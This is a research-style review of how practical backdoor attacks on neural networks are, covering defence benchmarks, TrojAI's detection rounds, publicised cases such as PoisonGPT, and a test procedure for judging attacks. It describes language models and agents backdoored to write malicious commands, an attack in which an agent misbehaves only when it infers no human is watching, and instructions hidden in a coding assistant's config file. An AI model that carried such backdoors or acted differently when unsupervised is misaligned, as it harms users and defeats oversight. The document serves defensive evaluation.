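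Defences do not always perform worse on harder data. Metasift, which filters the data before training, ruined accuracy on CIFAR-100 but was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K, so testing it only on CIFAR-100 would have missed its value. The attacks may explain part of the difference, because two of the five failed on ImageNet-1K even without a defence and were left out of the averages for that dataset.

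Several defences also damaged networks that had no backdoor. NAD left a clean ImageNet-1K network with 0.1% accuracy, and I-BAU left one with 1.2%. A company that doesn't know whether its model is poisoned would risk this loss of accuracy every time it used such a defence. When Abad and colleagues repeated one simple attack on CIFAR-100 ten times, the attack success rate also varied considerably by chance for more than half of the defences.

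These figures probably understate what a careful defender could do. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which its inventors had often chosen for smaller datasets, and they acknowledge that tuning might have improved the results. A company protecting an ImageNet-sized model would presumably adjust the settings, especially after seeing accuracy fall to 1%.

A defence that works only on MNIST makes attacks look less practical than they are, because readers assume that large systems have the same protection. Attacks look more practical than they are when they are tested against no defence, or against one with unsuitable settings. The newest of the five attacks that defence papers use most dates from 2021, so a defence may score well because it was tested only on attacks that its inventors already understood.

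### TrojAI's hidden models

A research team that tests its own detector knows how it made the poisoned models and can adjust the detector until it finds them. TrojAI, the US intelligence programme, was set up to prevent this. IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, paid several teams to build detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested them on models the teams never saw. According to Reese and colleagues, the programme produced 19,264 models for these tests, about half of them with backdoors. The models included image classifiers, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

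Each detection round had up to three sets of models. NIST released a training set for teams to develop their detectors and kept a test set on its own computers. Teams submitted their software, which ran without internet access, and received a score. Since a team could learn something about the test set by submitting many versions, NIST often kept a third set to check for this. Early rounds supplied about 1,000 training models. Some later rounds supplied only one clean model and one poisoned model, which is closer to what a company would have.

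The main metric was ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

Two approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion, did best. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's weights. It is fast and works well on small models when the defender has similar models for comparison, but it became less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model behave as a backdoored one would. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach, especially in the later rounds with larger models.

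One method for finding Trojans in PDF malware detectors reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99, and the best detectors from four teams had perfect scores in a round on language models. The language models were easier to inspect in one respect, because NIST had made them by fine-tuning public models. Reese and colleagues note that a detector can then look for suspicious differences from the original, which is impossible when a model has been trained from scratch and nobody has a clean version.

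Detectors often failed to generalize to other models, even for the same task. NIST ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on one another's models. One team's detector did well in its own round but poorly in the rounds before and after. Another team's detectors improved over time, and its last ones also did well on models from two rounds earlier. Detectors often scored better on the training models than on the hidden ones, which is a sign of overfitting. However, NIST found no evidence that teams had fitted their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

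A good ROC-AUC may also overstate how useful a detector is in practice, because half of the test models were poisoned. Suppose a detector catches 95% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a TrojAI round, 95% of its alarms would be correct, but on a website where one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, fewer than 2% would be correct. False alarms were a problem throughout the programme, partly because of the natural Trojans described earlier.

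Removing a backdoor proved harder than detecting one. NIST scored the attempts with a measure called fidelity:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

A repair's fidelity is the share of the attack success rate (ASR) it removes multiplied by the share of accuracy it keeps. If a repair cuts the ASR from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 95% to 76%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For a clean model, the first factor counts as 1. On traffic-sign classifiers, a simple method that deleted weights scored 0.52, while one that corrected the network's internal signals scored at least 0.94. The better method was trained on 288 similar networks, half of them poisoned, which few companies could assemble. In a snapshot of results for large language models, the best score was 0.52, compared with 0.45 for the example program that NIST gave the teams. Reese and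 colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain they have completely removed a backdoor.

#### Backdoors that usually fail

A backdoor with a low attack success rate might leave fainter traces in the model. The programme tested this on models that NIST had rejected because their backdoors were too weak.

In a question-answering round, the researchers reran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on the rejected models described earlier. The detectors worked almost as well, losing a median of less than 0.05 in ROC-AUC.

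The result for language models was different. The researchers took the four detectors with perfect scores and tested them on 12 models in which every trigger had an ASR below 95%. Performance varied greatly and at worst fell to roughly the level of guessing. Twelve models are too few to say how often this would happen, and a trigger counted as weak here could still have an ASR of 90%. The weak backdoors were also failed attempts at strong ones, so a deliberately weak backdoor might be easier or harder to find. Even so, a perfect score on strong backdoors does not guarantee that a detector will find weaker ones.

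### Testing against a competent opponent

An attack paper should test its backdoor against a competent defender, who applies ordinary data filtering and later training, with settings chosen for good performance, and then a current defence tuned to the victim's data. The defender should also be free to use protections outside the model. For example, one agent backdoor survived all three stages of training, but its 92.7% ASR is the share of prompts for which the model wrote the malicious command, whether or not the command ran. Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before execution, restricting what an agent may do and asking a person to approve risky operations. An agent that could not run downloaded programs would be safe from this payload even if the backdoor remained in the model.

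A defence paper should test an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and tries to get round it. Only about 58% of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed considered one. This matters because even an inspection that has caught every ordinary backdoor will miss the one that activates on quantization if it examines only the full-precision model. TrojAI's hidden models prevented teams from tailoring detectors to known answers, but are only a partial substitute for an adaptive attacker. Reese and colleagues say that many early rounds used simple attacks and that their work on advanced ones was limited.

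An adaptive attacker may have to make trade-offs to avoid detection, such as accepting a lower ASR or poisoning more examples. A defence paper should report these trade-offs as well as whether the attack evaded the defence.

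## What has been found outside the laboratory

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted the backdoors themselves. Journalists and security companies use "poisoned" and "backdoored" to mean several different things, so news stories about such AI are a poor guide to whether anyone attacks real systems this way. The table sorts the best-known cases by what happened.

| What happened | Example | Hidden trigger in the model? | Real attacker? |
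|---|---|---|---|
| Someone attacked a deployed model using a hidden trigger | No confirmed public case | | |
| Researchers demonstrated an attack | PoisonGPT | In some cases | No |
| Someone packed malicious code into a model file | Malware on Hugging Face | No | Apparently |
| Someone manipulated the content that a model learns from | Gmail's spam filter | No | Yes |
| An insider sabotaged training | ByteDance intern | None reported | Reportedly |

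In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers were not appearing in the wild, and that most publicly disclosed cases were academic demonstrations or fairly simple poisoning attempts. The backdoored models publicised later that year, described below, were also demonstrations.

### Demonstrations by researchers

In the best-known demonstration, *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin altered GPT-J-6B, an open-weight language model made by the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the altered model named Yuri Gagarin, but it answered other questions normally. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is weak evidence that the change was hard to detect, since such a benchmark is unlikely to reveal a false answer about the moon landing.

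Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. Only EleutherAI's own administrators can upload models under the correct name, so the trick depends on a user's typing error. Hugging Face disabled the page after they publicly described the model as malicious. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI harm, the page had warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only. In the same report, Huynh called the model ["mostly an educational example with little impact"]. The demonstration proves that someone can put a tampered model online under a misleading name, but the page's warning makes it a poor test of how many people would be fooled.

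PoisonGPT is also a borderline Trojan attack. A question about the moon landing activates its hidden behaviour, but ordinary users might ask the same question, and asking it gives the attacker no special control.

Later demonstrations focused on how little time or money it takes to make a backdoored model. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, which took 30 minutes to train on a single graphics card. In *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, Chaos Labs researchers gave themselves a day to backdoor a very small open-weight model, with 0.6 billion parameters. TrojanMaxxing, the study of edited weights described earlier, had AI agents make the edits. Each backdoor cost less than $30, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly*.

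The most widely reported case of 2026 was an experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the security company Semgrep. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, ten poisoned examples were enough to make a model reliably write code that would let attackers run commands on someone else's computer. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. The article mentions no trigger. A model that wrote such code for every user would be dangerous, but it would not contain a Trojan as defined here, and people doing ordinary code review would have many chances to notice the problem.

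These prices cover only making the model, not getting someone to use it or delivering the trigger. Some of the companies that publicise the threat also sell protection against it. The PoisonGPT article advertises a forthcoming tool for proving where a model came from, and AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* presents the company's work on Trojan models as part of securing its own product. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with claims about how likely an attack is, though not to doubt that the backdoors worked.

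flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* objects that a malicious adaptation of an open-weight model is a new file with a new hash. Users who accept only the official release, and check its hash, are therefore unaffected. This is a good answer to PoisonGPT, because the tampered file would fail the check. It does not help if the original publisher planted the backdoor, or if a user deliberately chooses a version that a stranger has adapted.

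### Malicious code in model files

Malware has appeared in model repositories, but it works differently from a Trojan attack. Some model formats can contain code as well as weights, and a computer may run this code as soon as it loads the file. The attacker needs no trigger, and the neural network itself may be sound.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), a study of detecting malicious models by watching what they do when run, found real malware on Hugging Face. One model contained a reverse shell, a program that connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. The researchers reported the case to Hugging Face and to Amazon, whose cloud service hosted the attacker's server. Hugging Face removed the model within two days, and Amazon acted against the server.

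Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or at most 0.04%. People do use model repositories to distribute harmful files, so an attacker could distribute a backdoored network the same way. The figure cannot serve as an estimate of how many networks have backdoors, because investigators can read malicious code to see what it does but cannot read a network's weights in the same way. They would find more malicious code than backdoors even if the two were equally common.

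### Manipulated content and insider sabotage

Reese and colleagues describe how attackers adapted their tactics to get past Gmail's spam classifier and gradually changed what it treated as unwanted mail. These spammers poisoned a widely used system for profit, but they were trying to change how it classified spam in general. With a Trojan attack, the filter would keep blocking ordinary spam and let through only spam containing a secret mark.

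The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, is a more recent example of manipulated content. A study in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by the trade publication ExecutiveGov, describes the network's coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. Follow-up research by the Atlantic Council found that popular chatbots cite websites associated with the network. Chatbots can cite pages found through a live web search, so these citations do not prove that the propaganda entered any model's training data. The propagandists also have no use for a trigger, since they want as many people as possible to see the false claims.

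The evidence for insider sabotage is thinner. For the ByteDance case mentioned earlier, Reese and colleagues cite a Reuters article that relied on a Chinese news source, and they say information about the case is limited. The alleged changes to the training code could simply have ruined the model without adding a backdoor. The other insider cases they list involve theft, such as engineers accused of taking Tesla's self-driving code or Google's AI trade secrets to other companies. These cases show that insiders abuse their access to AI systems, but someone who wants to sell a working model has no obvious reason to put a backdoor in it.

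### How much a clean scan proves

The TrojAI programme also looked for backdoors by running its detection methods on models from public repositories. Reese and colleagues report that these tests had not identified any coordinated attacks on widely deployed AI systems, but they warn that this does not guarantee safety. The result also does not rule out smaller attacks, such as one person uploading a single backdoored model that few people used.

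How much a result like this proves depends on how many models the researchers scanned and how good the detector was. Suppose that a share p of all models have backdoors, and that the detector catches a share s of those and never flags a clean model. A randomly chosen model then has a probability of p × s of being flagged. The chance that a scan of N models flags none of them is:

(1 − p × s)^N ≈ e^(−N × p × s)

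The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. If backdoors were any more common than that, a completely clean scan would be an unlikely piece of luck. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is:

p ≤ 3 / (N × s)

The table applies the formula to a repository of two million models, roughly the size of Hugging Face.

| Models scanned (N) | Share of backdoors caught (s) | Upper bound on prevalence | Backdoored models that could remain |
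|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.33% | 6,700 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.6% | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 6% | 120,000 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 0.006% | 120 |
| Any number | 0% | None | Any number |

If a detector that catches half of all backdoors found none in a scan of 1,000 models, that would rule out widespread backdoors, but there could still be 12,000 backdoored models. If backdoors were as rare as the malicious code that JFrog counted, at 0.04% of models, such a scan would find nothing 82% of the time.

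Reese and colleagues do not give the number of models (N) or the detection rate (s) where they report the result, so a reader cannot calculate a bound from it. They could easily have counted the models, but the detection rate is much harder to know, because researchers measure it on backdoors that they or their colleagues planted, and a real attacker may use a kind of trigger that was never tested. Reese and colleagues found that many TrojAI detectors were extremely sensitive to the characteristics of the trigger and to training settings such as the learning rate. TrojAI also did not cover audio models, advanced reasoning models or AI agents.

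In one TrojAI experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to recognise from a language model's internal activity when a backdoor was active. The best probes had an average ROC-AUC of 0.998 for backdoors planted in one way, but the average fell to 0.865 when the researchers changed a single detail of how they trained the backdoor. The probes learned from examples that contained the real trigger, an advantage that someone scanning a stranger's model would not have.

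Some triggers are even harder to scan for. Reese and colleagues describe a research attack called AdaptiveBackdoor, in which an AI agent misbehaves only when it infers that no human is supervising it. A detector that searches for a fixed word or pattern could miss this attack, and its success rate on fixed patterns would not show how often that happens.

Commentators disagree about how good current detectors are. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that nobody has the tools to detect backdoors in open-weight models reliably. The flyingpenguin article replies that Anthropic's probes scored above 99% on a measure equivalent to ROC-AUC when tested on backdoored models. But Anthropic had made those models itself, so the score does not measure s for an unknown attacker's backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026)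 describes research towards a scanner that could check large numbers of open-weight language models. Such a tool would make N much larger, but the last row of the table shows that a large N does not help if s is zero.

An investigator who has to check many false alarms may dismiss a real backdoor as a natural Trojan. If the detector catches 80% of backdoors and investigators recognise half of those, s is 40%, and the bound for 1,000 models rises to 0.75%.

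The formula also assumes a random sample. Scanning the most popular models is more useful for protecting users, but it gives no upper bound on the number of backdoors among obscure ones. Scans of public repositories don't cover models that a company trains for itself or buys privately, which is where an insider or a dishonest supplier would act.

A clean scan gives modest reassurance to a company checking a single download. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the detector catches half of all backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor to about one in 2,000.

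### Do attackers have cheaper options?

There may be no known cases because attackers have easier ways to get what they want. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about attacks on machine learning in general. Researchers design adversarial examples using gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would alter a model's output. The paper argues that real attackers use simple tactics instead, and that security staff have therefore given little priority to defences against the sophisticated attacks in research papers.

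Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the system was unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages. The researchers examined these by hand and found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found tricks known for decades.

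This is weak evidence about Trojan attacks, though it is good evidence about how phishing sites get past a detector. The sample contained only pages that the system was unsure about. A working backdoor would make the system confidently label a phishing page as safe, so the page would never have entered the sample. Also, simple Trojan attacks, such as putting a patch on some training images, don't require the attacker to compute gradients, so the paper's title could be true even if such attacks were common.

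The economic part of the argument applies to Trojan attacks more directly. Apruzzese and colleagues say that a real attacker will choose the cheapest strategy that achieves the goal, and that researchers seldom measure cost properly. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences they reviewed, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time. They also studied a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first, so a criminal in a hurry might well have preferred the third-place method. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

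The model is also only one part of the system an attacker has to beat. Facebook's spam detection, another of the case studies, has several layers, some of which use no machine learning. A backdoor in one layer's model would not help a spammer if another layer blocked the messages.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from a different set of cases. It reviews what others had described as real-world attacks, mostly from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some cases, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. In others, academics had attacked a real system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it.

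Later papers sometimes repeat this evidence as if it were settled. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the statement that there is no concrete evidence of any real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it adds no observations to those from 2022. Apruzzese and colleagues were more cautious, and wrote on their conference poster that real attackers may compute gradients, but that nobody can prove it yet.

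### Persistence and deniability

The main reply to the economic argument is that a hidden trigger can remain in a model for as long as people use the model, and its effects can look like an accidental error. Cheaper attacks often lack these advantages. Reese and colleagues expect the incentives for persistent, hidden backdoors to grow as AI spreads into critical infrastructure.

An attack that rarely works can still give an attacker more access than one that often works, if it stays undetected for longer. In an invented example, malicious code in a model file works in half of all attempts, but the victim discovers it after two days, so the attacker gets an average of one day of access per attempt. A backdoor that works in one attempt in 20 but goes unnoticed for 200 days gives an average of ten days. Which attack is more useful depends on the attacker's goal. A thief who needs ten minutes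 to copy a password file gains nothing from the extra days, while an intelligence service might value them highly.

Some attacks that require fewer resources are also persistent. Reese and colleagues describe an attack on AI coding assistants that hides instructions in a shared configuration file. Once the file is in a software project, it affects all the code the assistant writes there, and the attacker never has to alter the model. Unlike with a Trojan in a neural network, a programmer who finds the instructions can read them, delete them and see that someone put them there on purpose.

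A backdoor in a network's weights is easier to deny because honest training can produce similar faults. Reese and colleagues say that natural Trojans blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one. A supplier whose model sometimes wrote insecure code could blame poor training data. But this excuse is less believable when the attacker's control is more precise. If a rare string of characters always made the model run a program from one particular server, few people would believe it was an accident.

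An attacker who wants quick money therefore has little reason to use a hidden trigger. Neither of the known incidents involved one: spammers shifted a filter, and someone put a reverse shell in a model file. The attackers with the most to gain from a Trojan are patient and well funded, and they want the attack to stay secret. They are also the least likely to appear in a public incident database, so the lack of known cases is much weaker evidence against Trojan use by them than by ordinary criminals.

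## A test procedure for judging practicality

Each of the earlier tests changes one part of the standard experiment and leaves the rest ideal. A real attacker faces all the difficulties at once, so judging practicality requires a single procedure that follows the attack from placing the poison to presenting the trigger. Reviewers can use it to see what a paper has left out, auditors can run it on published attacks, and companies can run it on their own training pipelines.

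1. State the threat model. Name someone who could carry out the attack and list what that person knows and can change. Write down the lowest attack success rate (ASR) that would be useful to the attacker and the largest loss of clean accuracy that the victim would overlook.
2. Fix the poison count and the budget. Convert any poisoning rate into a number of examples, and estimate the cost of placing them, including the ones that filters will discard.
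3. Hide the victim from the attack's designer. Someone else chooses the victim's data, the training pipeline and the conditions that the trigger will meet.
4. Reproduce the published result under its original conditions. Train clean models as well, and measure their response to the same triggers.
5. Add one realistic condition at a time, then add all of them together.
6. Repeat every set-up over several training runs with new random choices.
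7. Report all the runs, including those in which the backdoor never formed.

In step 1, a success must be an outcome the attacker would want. According to *BadDet+* (2026), earlier tests on object detectors counted an attack as successful whenever the detector reported the attacker's label, even if it also reported the true one. But a car that reads one sign as both "stop" and "speed limit" may still stop. The minimum ASR depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and the consequences of a failed attempt. Setting this minimum before the test keeps the tester from deciding afterward that a result such as 15% was good enough.

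Step 3 has different people design the attack and test it, whereas one researcher does both in the standard experiment. The tester hides the victim from the designer, much as TrojAI hid poisoned models from the teams that built detectors. The designer might receive a description of the task and some public data, then hand over poisoned images. If the designer may see the result and try again, the threat model must include an explanation of how a real attacker could do the same.

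Step 4 reproduces the attack under its original conditions to catch errors in copying it. If the ASR there is far below the published figure, later failures are weak evidence that the attack is impractical. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* describes CIFAR-10 as unrealistic for models that several organisations train together, but kept it in its benchmark as a reference for checking its copies of nine attacks. Earlier papers had often reported ASRs above 80% on CIFAR-10, but three of the nine attacks stayed below 30% when the benchmark ran them all with the same architecture and training settings.

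The same benchmark shows why step 6 is necessary. One attack's ASR fell from 100% to 0% within two epochs (passes through the training data) and returned to 100% two epochs later. A researcher could have reported either figure, depending on when training stopped. The tester should therefore choose the stopping point by a rule the victim would use, such as the best accuracy on clean data.

### Why the conditions have to be combined

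An attack can pass a separate test for each condition and still fail when the conditions occur together. Suppose the trigger gives the target label a lead of 10 points over the next label in the network's internal scores. Fine-tuning reduces this lead by 6 points, and so does the blur of a cheap camera. The attack always works with either change alone, because the target label still leads by 4 points, but it always fails with both, because the label then trails by 2.

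Published experiments also show that an attack's success in one test does little to predict its success in another. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared attacks by an outsider who supplies a pre-trained image model. One attack, Latent Backdoor, was designed to survive fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, it had an ASR of 95.3% after the victim fine-tuned the whole model, while the ASR of the simple BadNets patch fell from 72.4% to 30.4%. When the attacker prepared the model on ten ImageNet classes and the victim used it for CIFAR-10, BadNets had an ASR of 77.0% and Latent Backdoor 10.0%, no better than chance with ten classes. The triggers were more transparent in the fine-tuning test, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, either test alone would have misled a company that fine-tunes models on its own data.

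The amount of poison can also affect whether a backdoor survives a defence. Wu and colleagues measured ASRs at five poisoning rates, before and after various defences. With no defence, more poison mostly meant a higher ASR. After four defences based on fine-tuning, the ASR typically rose with the poisoning rate up to a point, then fell sharply at higher rates. To find out why, they examined one clean-label attack. The model trained with 5% poisoned data already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning changed it little. With 10% poisoned data, the figure was 92%, and fine-tuning changed the model much more. An attacker who chose the poisoning rate using only the ASR straight after training could therefore use too much poison.

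Success and concealment also need to be measured on the same model. In the vertical federated learning benchmark, a simple statistic separated malicious from ordinary data almost perfectly (ROC-AUC close to 1) when an attack worked, but the ROC-AUC fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 when the attack success rate (ASR) was below 20%. A paper could truthfully report a high ASR from one experiment and good concealment from another, although no single model had both.

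Tajalli and colleagues found a similar conflict between kinds of inspection. They measured the traces that ten attacks left in the images, the network's internal representations and its weights. No attack left the smallest traces in all three places. Attacks that changed the images less tended to leave slightly larger traces in the weights, with an average rank correlation of −0.28 within each dataset. An attacker whose victim inspects both the data and the finished model therefore has a harder task than the results for either inspection alone suggest.

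Testing every combination of conditions soon requires many set-ups. Five conditions produce 2⁵ = 32 combinations, but step 5 requires only seven set-ups: the original experiment, five with one added condition each, and one with all five. If the attack fails in the last set-up, the tester can remove one condition at a time to find which ones are responsible.

### An invented example: from 99% to 10%

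All the figures in this example are invented. A paper reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 99% for an attack on face recognition in which an outsider contributes poisoned photographs. A tester estimates the attack's chance of success at each stage by studying one company that collects photographs from the public.

| Stage | Chance, if every earlier stage succeeded |
|---|---|
| Enough poison enters the training data | 0.3 |
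| The backdoor forms | 0.8 |
| It survives later training and compression | 0.7 |
| The trigger works at the door | 0.6 |

The chance that one attempt succeeds is:

0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.1008, or about 10%

The calculation leaves out the 99% because that is the success rate of a pasted trigger on a freshly trained model. It uses 0.6 instead, the success rate of a real object on the finished model. The result is rough. If each of the four estimates could be off by 0.1 in either direction, the answer could be anywhere from 4% to 20%.

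More attempts help the attacker less than one might expect. The first three stages happen once for each model, and together they have a 16.8% chance of success. If they fail, the trigger will never work, however often the attacker returns to the door. With k independent attempts on one model, the chance of at least one success is:

0.168 × (1 − 0.4^k)

Five attempts raise the attacker's chance of success from 10% to 17%, which is almost the maximum. Treating each attempt as an independent 10% chance would give 41%, but this is wrong because the attacker plants the backdoor only once.

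Adding targets improves the attacker's chances much more. An attacker who does not care which company falls victim could contribute photographs to 20 similar companies. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker can expect about two successes and has an 88% chance of at least one. If all 20 companies train on one shared dataset, the chance of at least one success cannot exceed 30%, because the poison either enters that dataset or does not.

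| Attacker's situation | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One company, one attempt | 10% |
| One company, five attempts | 17% |
| 20 companies with separate data, one attempt at each | 88% |
| 20 companies with one shared dataset, one attempt at each | 30% |

This attack is unlikely to help a burglar who wants to enter one particular building. It might be worthwhile for a criminal who would accept any of 20 buildings, even though each company faces the same risk in both cases.

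#### When multiplying is valid

The calculation works only because each chance assumes that all the earlier stages succeeded. Let E mean that the poison enters the data, F that the backdoor forms, S that it survives and T that the trigger works. The rule is:

P(E, F, S, T) = P(E) × P(F given E) × P(S given E and F) × P(T given E, F and S)

Papers rarely report these conditional probabilities. One paper might find that half of backdoors survive fine-tuning, and another might find that the trigger works in front of a camera for half of backdoored models before any fine-tuning. Multiplying the two gives 25%, but the true share of backdoors that pass both tests could be 50% if strong backdoors pass both and weak ones fail both. It could also be zero if the backdoors that survive fine-tuning are the same ones whose triggers fail in front of a camera.

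To measure the conditional chances, the tester has to pass the same models from stage to stage and run the camera test only on models whose backdoors survived. Running all the stages and counting the successes at the end is simpler. In the invented example, the success rate in this joint test would be 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 33.6% of attempts once the poison is in the data. The tester would need a separate estimate only for the chance of getting the poison into the data.

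### What existing platforms test

Researchers have built shared platforms to compare attacks and defences under the same conditions. *TrojanZoo* contains 8 attacks and 14 defences for image classifiers. Pang and colleagues trained ten backdoored models for every setting and tested each on 100 pairs of clean and triggered images, so their averages depend less on any single training run than most. *BackdoorBench*, which standardised the basic experiment, is larger, with over 11,000 combinations of attack and defence. It also records how many triggered images a model still labels correctly, because a defence can prevent the model from labelling a stop sign as a speed-limit sign but leave it giving the sign another wrong label.

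*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested text-generating language models in more than 200 experiments, covering 8 attacks, 7 defences and 6 models. It also tested unpoisoned models with and without the triggers, a control that many papers omit and that changes the interpretation of some results. In one test, the trigger was meant to make a model answer harmful requests. Backdoored versions of LLaMA-2-13B did so 90% of the time on average with the trigger, compared with 16% for the unpoisoned model. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 89% and 83%. The paper describes a sharp increase for every model, but a backdoor would add little for an attacker who wanted harmful answers from Mistral-7B.

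The defence results also depend on the attack. When the backdoor made LLaMA-2-7B refuse to answer, fine-tuning cut one attack's ASR from 99.0% to 11.2% and another's only from 94.5% to 70.1%. The paper's corresponding results for harmful requests are unreliable because the ASRs for undefended models are identical to those in another table for sentiment classification.

The table compares what the three platforms offer for the conditions in the procedure.

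| Condition | *TrojanZoo* | *BackdoorBench* | *BackdoorLLM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Supplies a pre-trained model | Alters the data or controls training | Alters data, weights, internal signals or prompts |
| Poison count | Not a limit on the attacker | Five rates, from 0.1% to 10% | Not varied in the main comparison |
| Victim's data differ from the attacker's | Yes, between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Not in the main comparison | Not in the main comparison |
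| Baseline rate of a clean model | Not among the attack metrics | Not among the metrics | Yes |
| Changes to the trigger | Size and transparency | Generalisation to changed triggers | Several kinds of text trigger |
| Later processing | Partial and full fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on a small clean set | Fine-tuning, pruning and quantization |

None of the three estimates the cost of getting poisoned data into a real dataset, includes photographs of a physical trigger, or tests all the conditions together. The first two use mostly small images, and the models in *BackdoorLLM* are several generations old. *BackdoorBench* also leaves out methods that are hard to implement or whose results vary widely, so its averages describe attacks that other people can reproduce fairly easily.

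Newer platforms broaden the range of systems tested more than the range of test conditions. *BackFed* (2025) standardises tests of backdoors in federated learning, and *BackdoorAgent* (2026) covers language-model agents that work in several steps. *ELBA-Bench* (2025) compares attacks on language models with and without fine-tuning, but the paper reports that it lacks robust support for defences. A tester can take the attacks, defences and training code from such a platform and use the time saved to add what is missing, mainly the access route and the real trigger.

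### A one-page reporting table

Tajalli and colleagues recommend that every evaluation report the threat model, poisoning rate, clean accuracy, ASR and the traces the attack leaves. The vertical federated learning benchmark adds stability across training runs, dependence on prior knowledge and the amount of computation the attacker needs. The table below combines these with the other conditions and applies them to two published attacks.

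The vision example is Gu and colleagues' yellow-square attack on road signs, chosen because its method, BadNets, appears in all three platforms. The language example is Hu and colleagues' attack on agents that run commands, with the file-path trigger and the largest model.

| What to report | Road signs (Gu and colleagues) | Command-running agent (Hu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A hired trainer with full control | Someone who can place documents in pretraining text |
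| Definition of success | A stop sign with the trigger becomes a speed-limit sign | At least one of 32 attempts produces the malicious command |
| Poison count | No limit, since the attacker does the training | About 500,000 documents (0.1%) |
| How the poison gets in | The customer hires the attacker | Not tested; the researchers added it directly |
| Victim's data | Known to the attacker | One public dataset, FineWeb |
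| Main ASR | 90.3%, with pasted triggers | 92.7%, after all training stages |
| Baseline rate of a clean model | Not reported for this error | 0% |
| Clean performance, backdoored and clean model | 89.3% and 90.0% | 58.5% and 58.3% after pretraining |
| Accidental activation | Not reported for similar stickers | At most 0.06% of samples without the trigger |
| Real trigger or real effect | One Post-it note on one sign | Not tested; the study counted commands written, whether or not they ran |
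| Later training | Part of a similar backdoor survived; ASR for a chosen label not reported | Three stages, with little loss |
| Filtering and inspection | The customer's accuracy test only | The poison bypassed the data filters |
| Variation between training runs | Not reported | One run at each of the lower poisoning rates |
| All conditions together | Not tested | Not tested |

The agent attack has much better evidence for survival and better controls, but its weak point is access to the training data. If the attacker had to place 500,000 documents as web comments, and 0.13% of attempts reached the training data, the attack would take about 385 million comments. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts only with their weaker trigger, so the most useful further experiment would measure a dose-response curve for the file path trigger, with the poison passing through the filters.

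In the road-sign attack, it is easy to see how an attacker could get access, but less clear that the trigger would work under real conditions. The next experiment should test the Trojaned network and a network without the Trojan on the same photographs of many signs with real stickers, taken at different distances and in different light.

A blank or negative cell marks an assumption that anyone who calls the attack practical still has to defend, but it does not make the attack impractical. How much each cell matters depends on the threat model. For example, when the attacker supplies a finished model, data filtering is irrelevant, but whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning may determine whether the attack works.

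### Cost and safety

Some set-ups can share training runs, because later training, compression and the camera all act on a model that already exists. Suppose the five conditions are hidden data, filtering, later training, compression and a real trigger. Only the first two require training from scratch, and their combinations give four versions of the dataset. Training five poisoned and five clean models for each version takes 40 runs. If each model took ten minutes to train, all 40 would take under seven hours.

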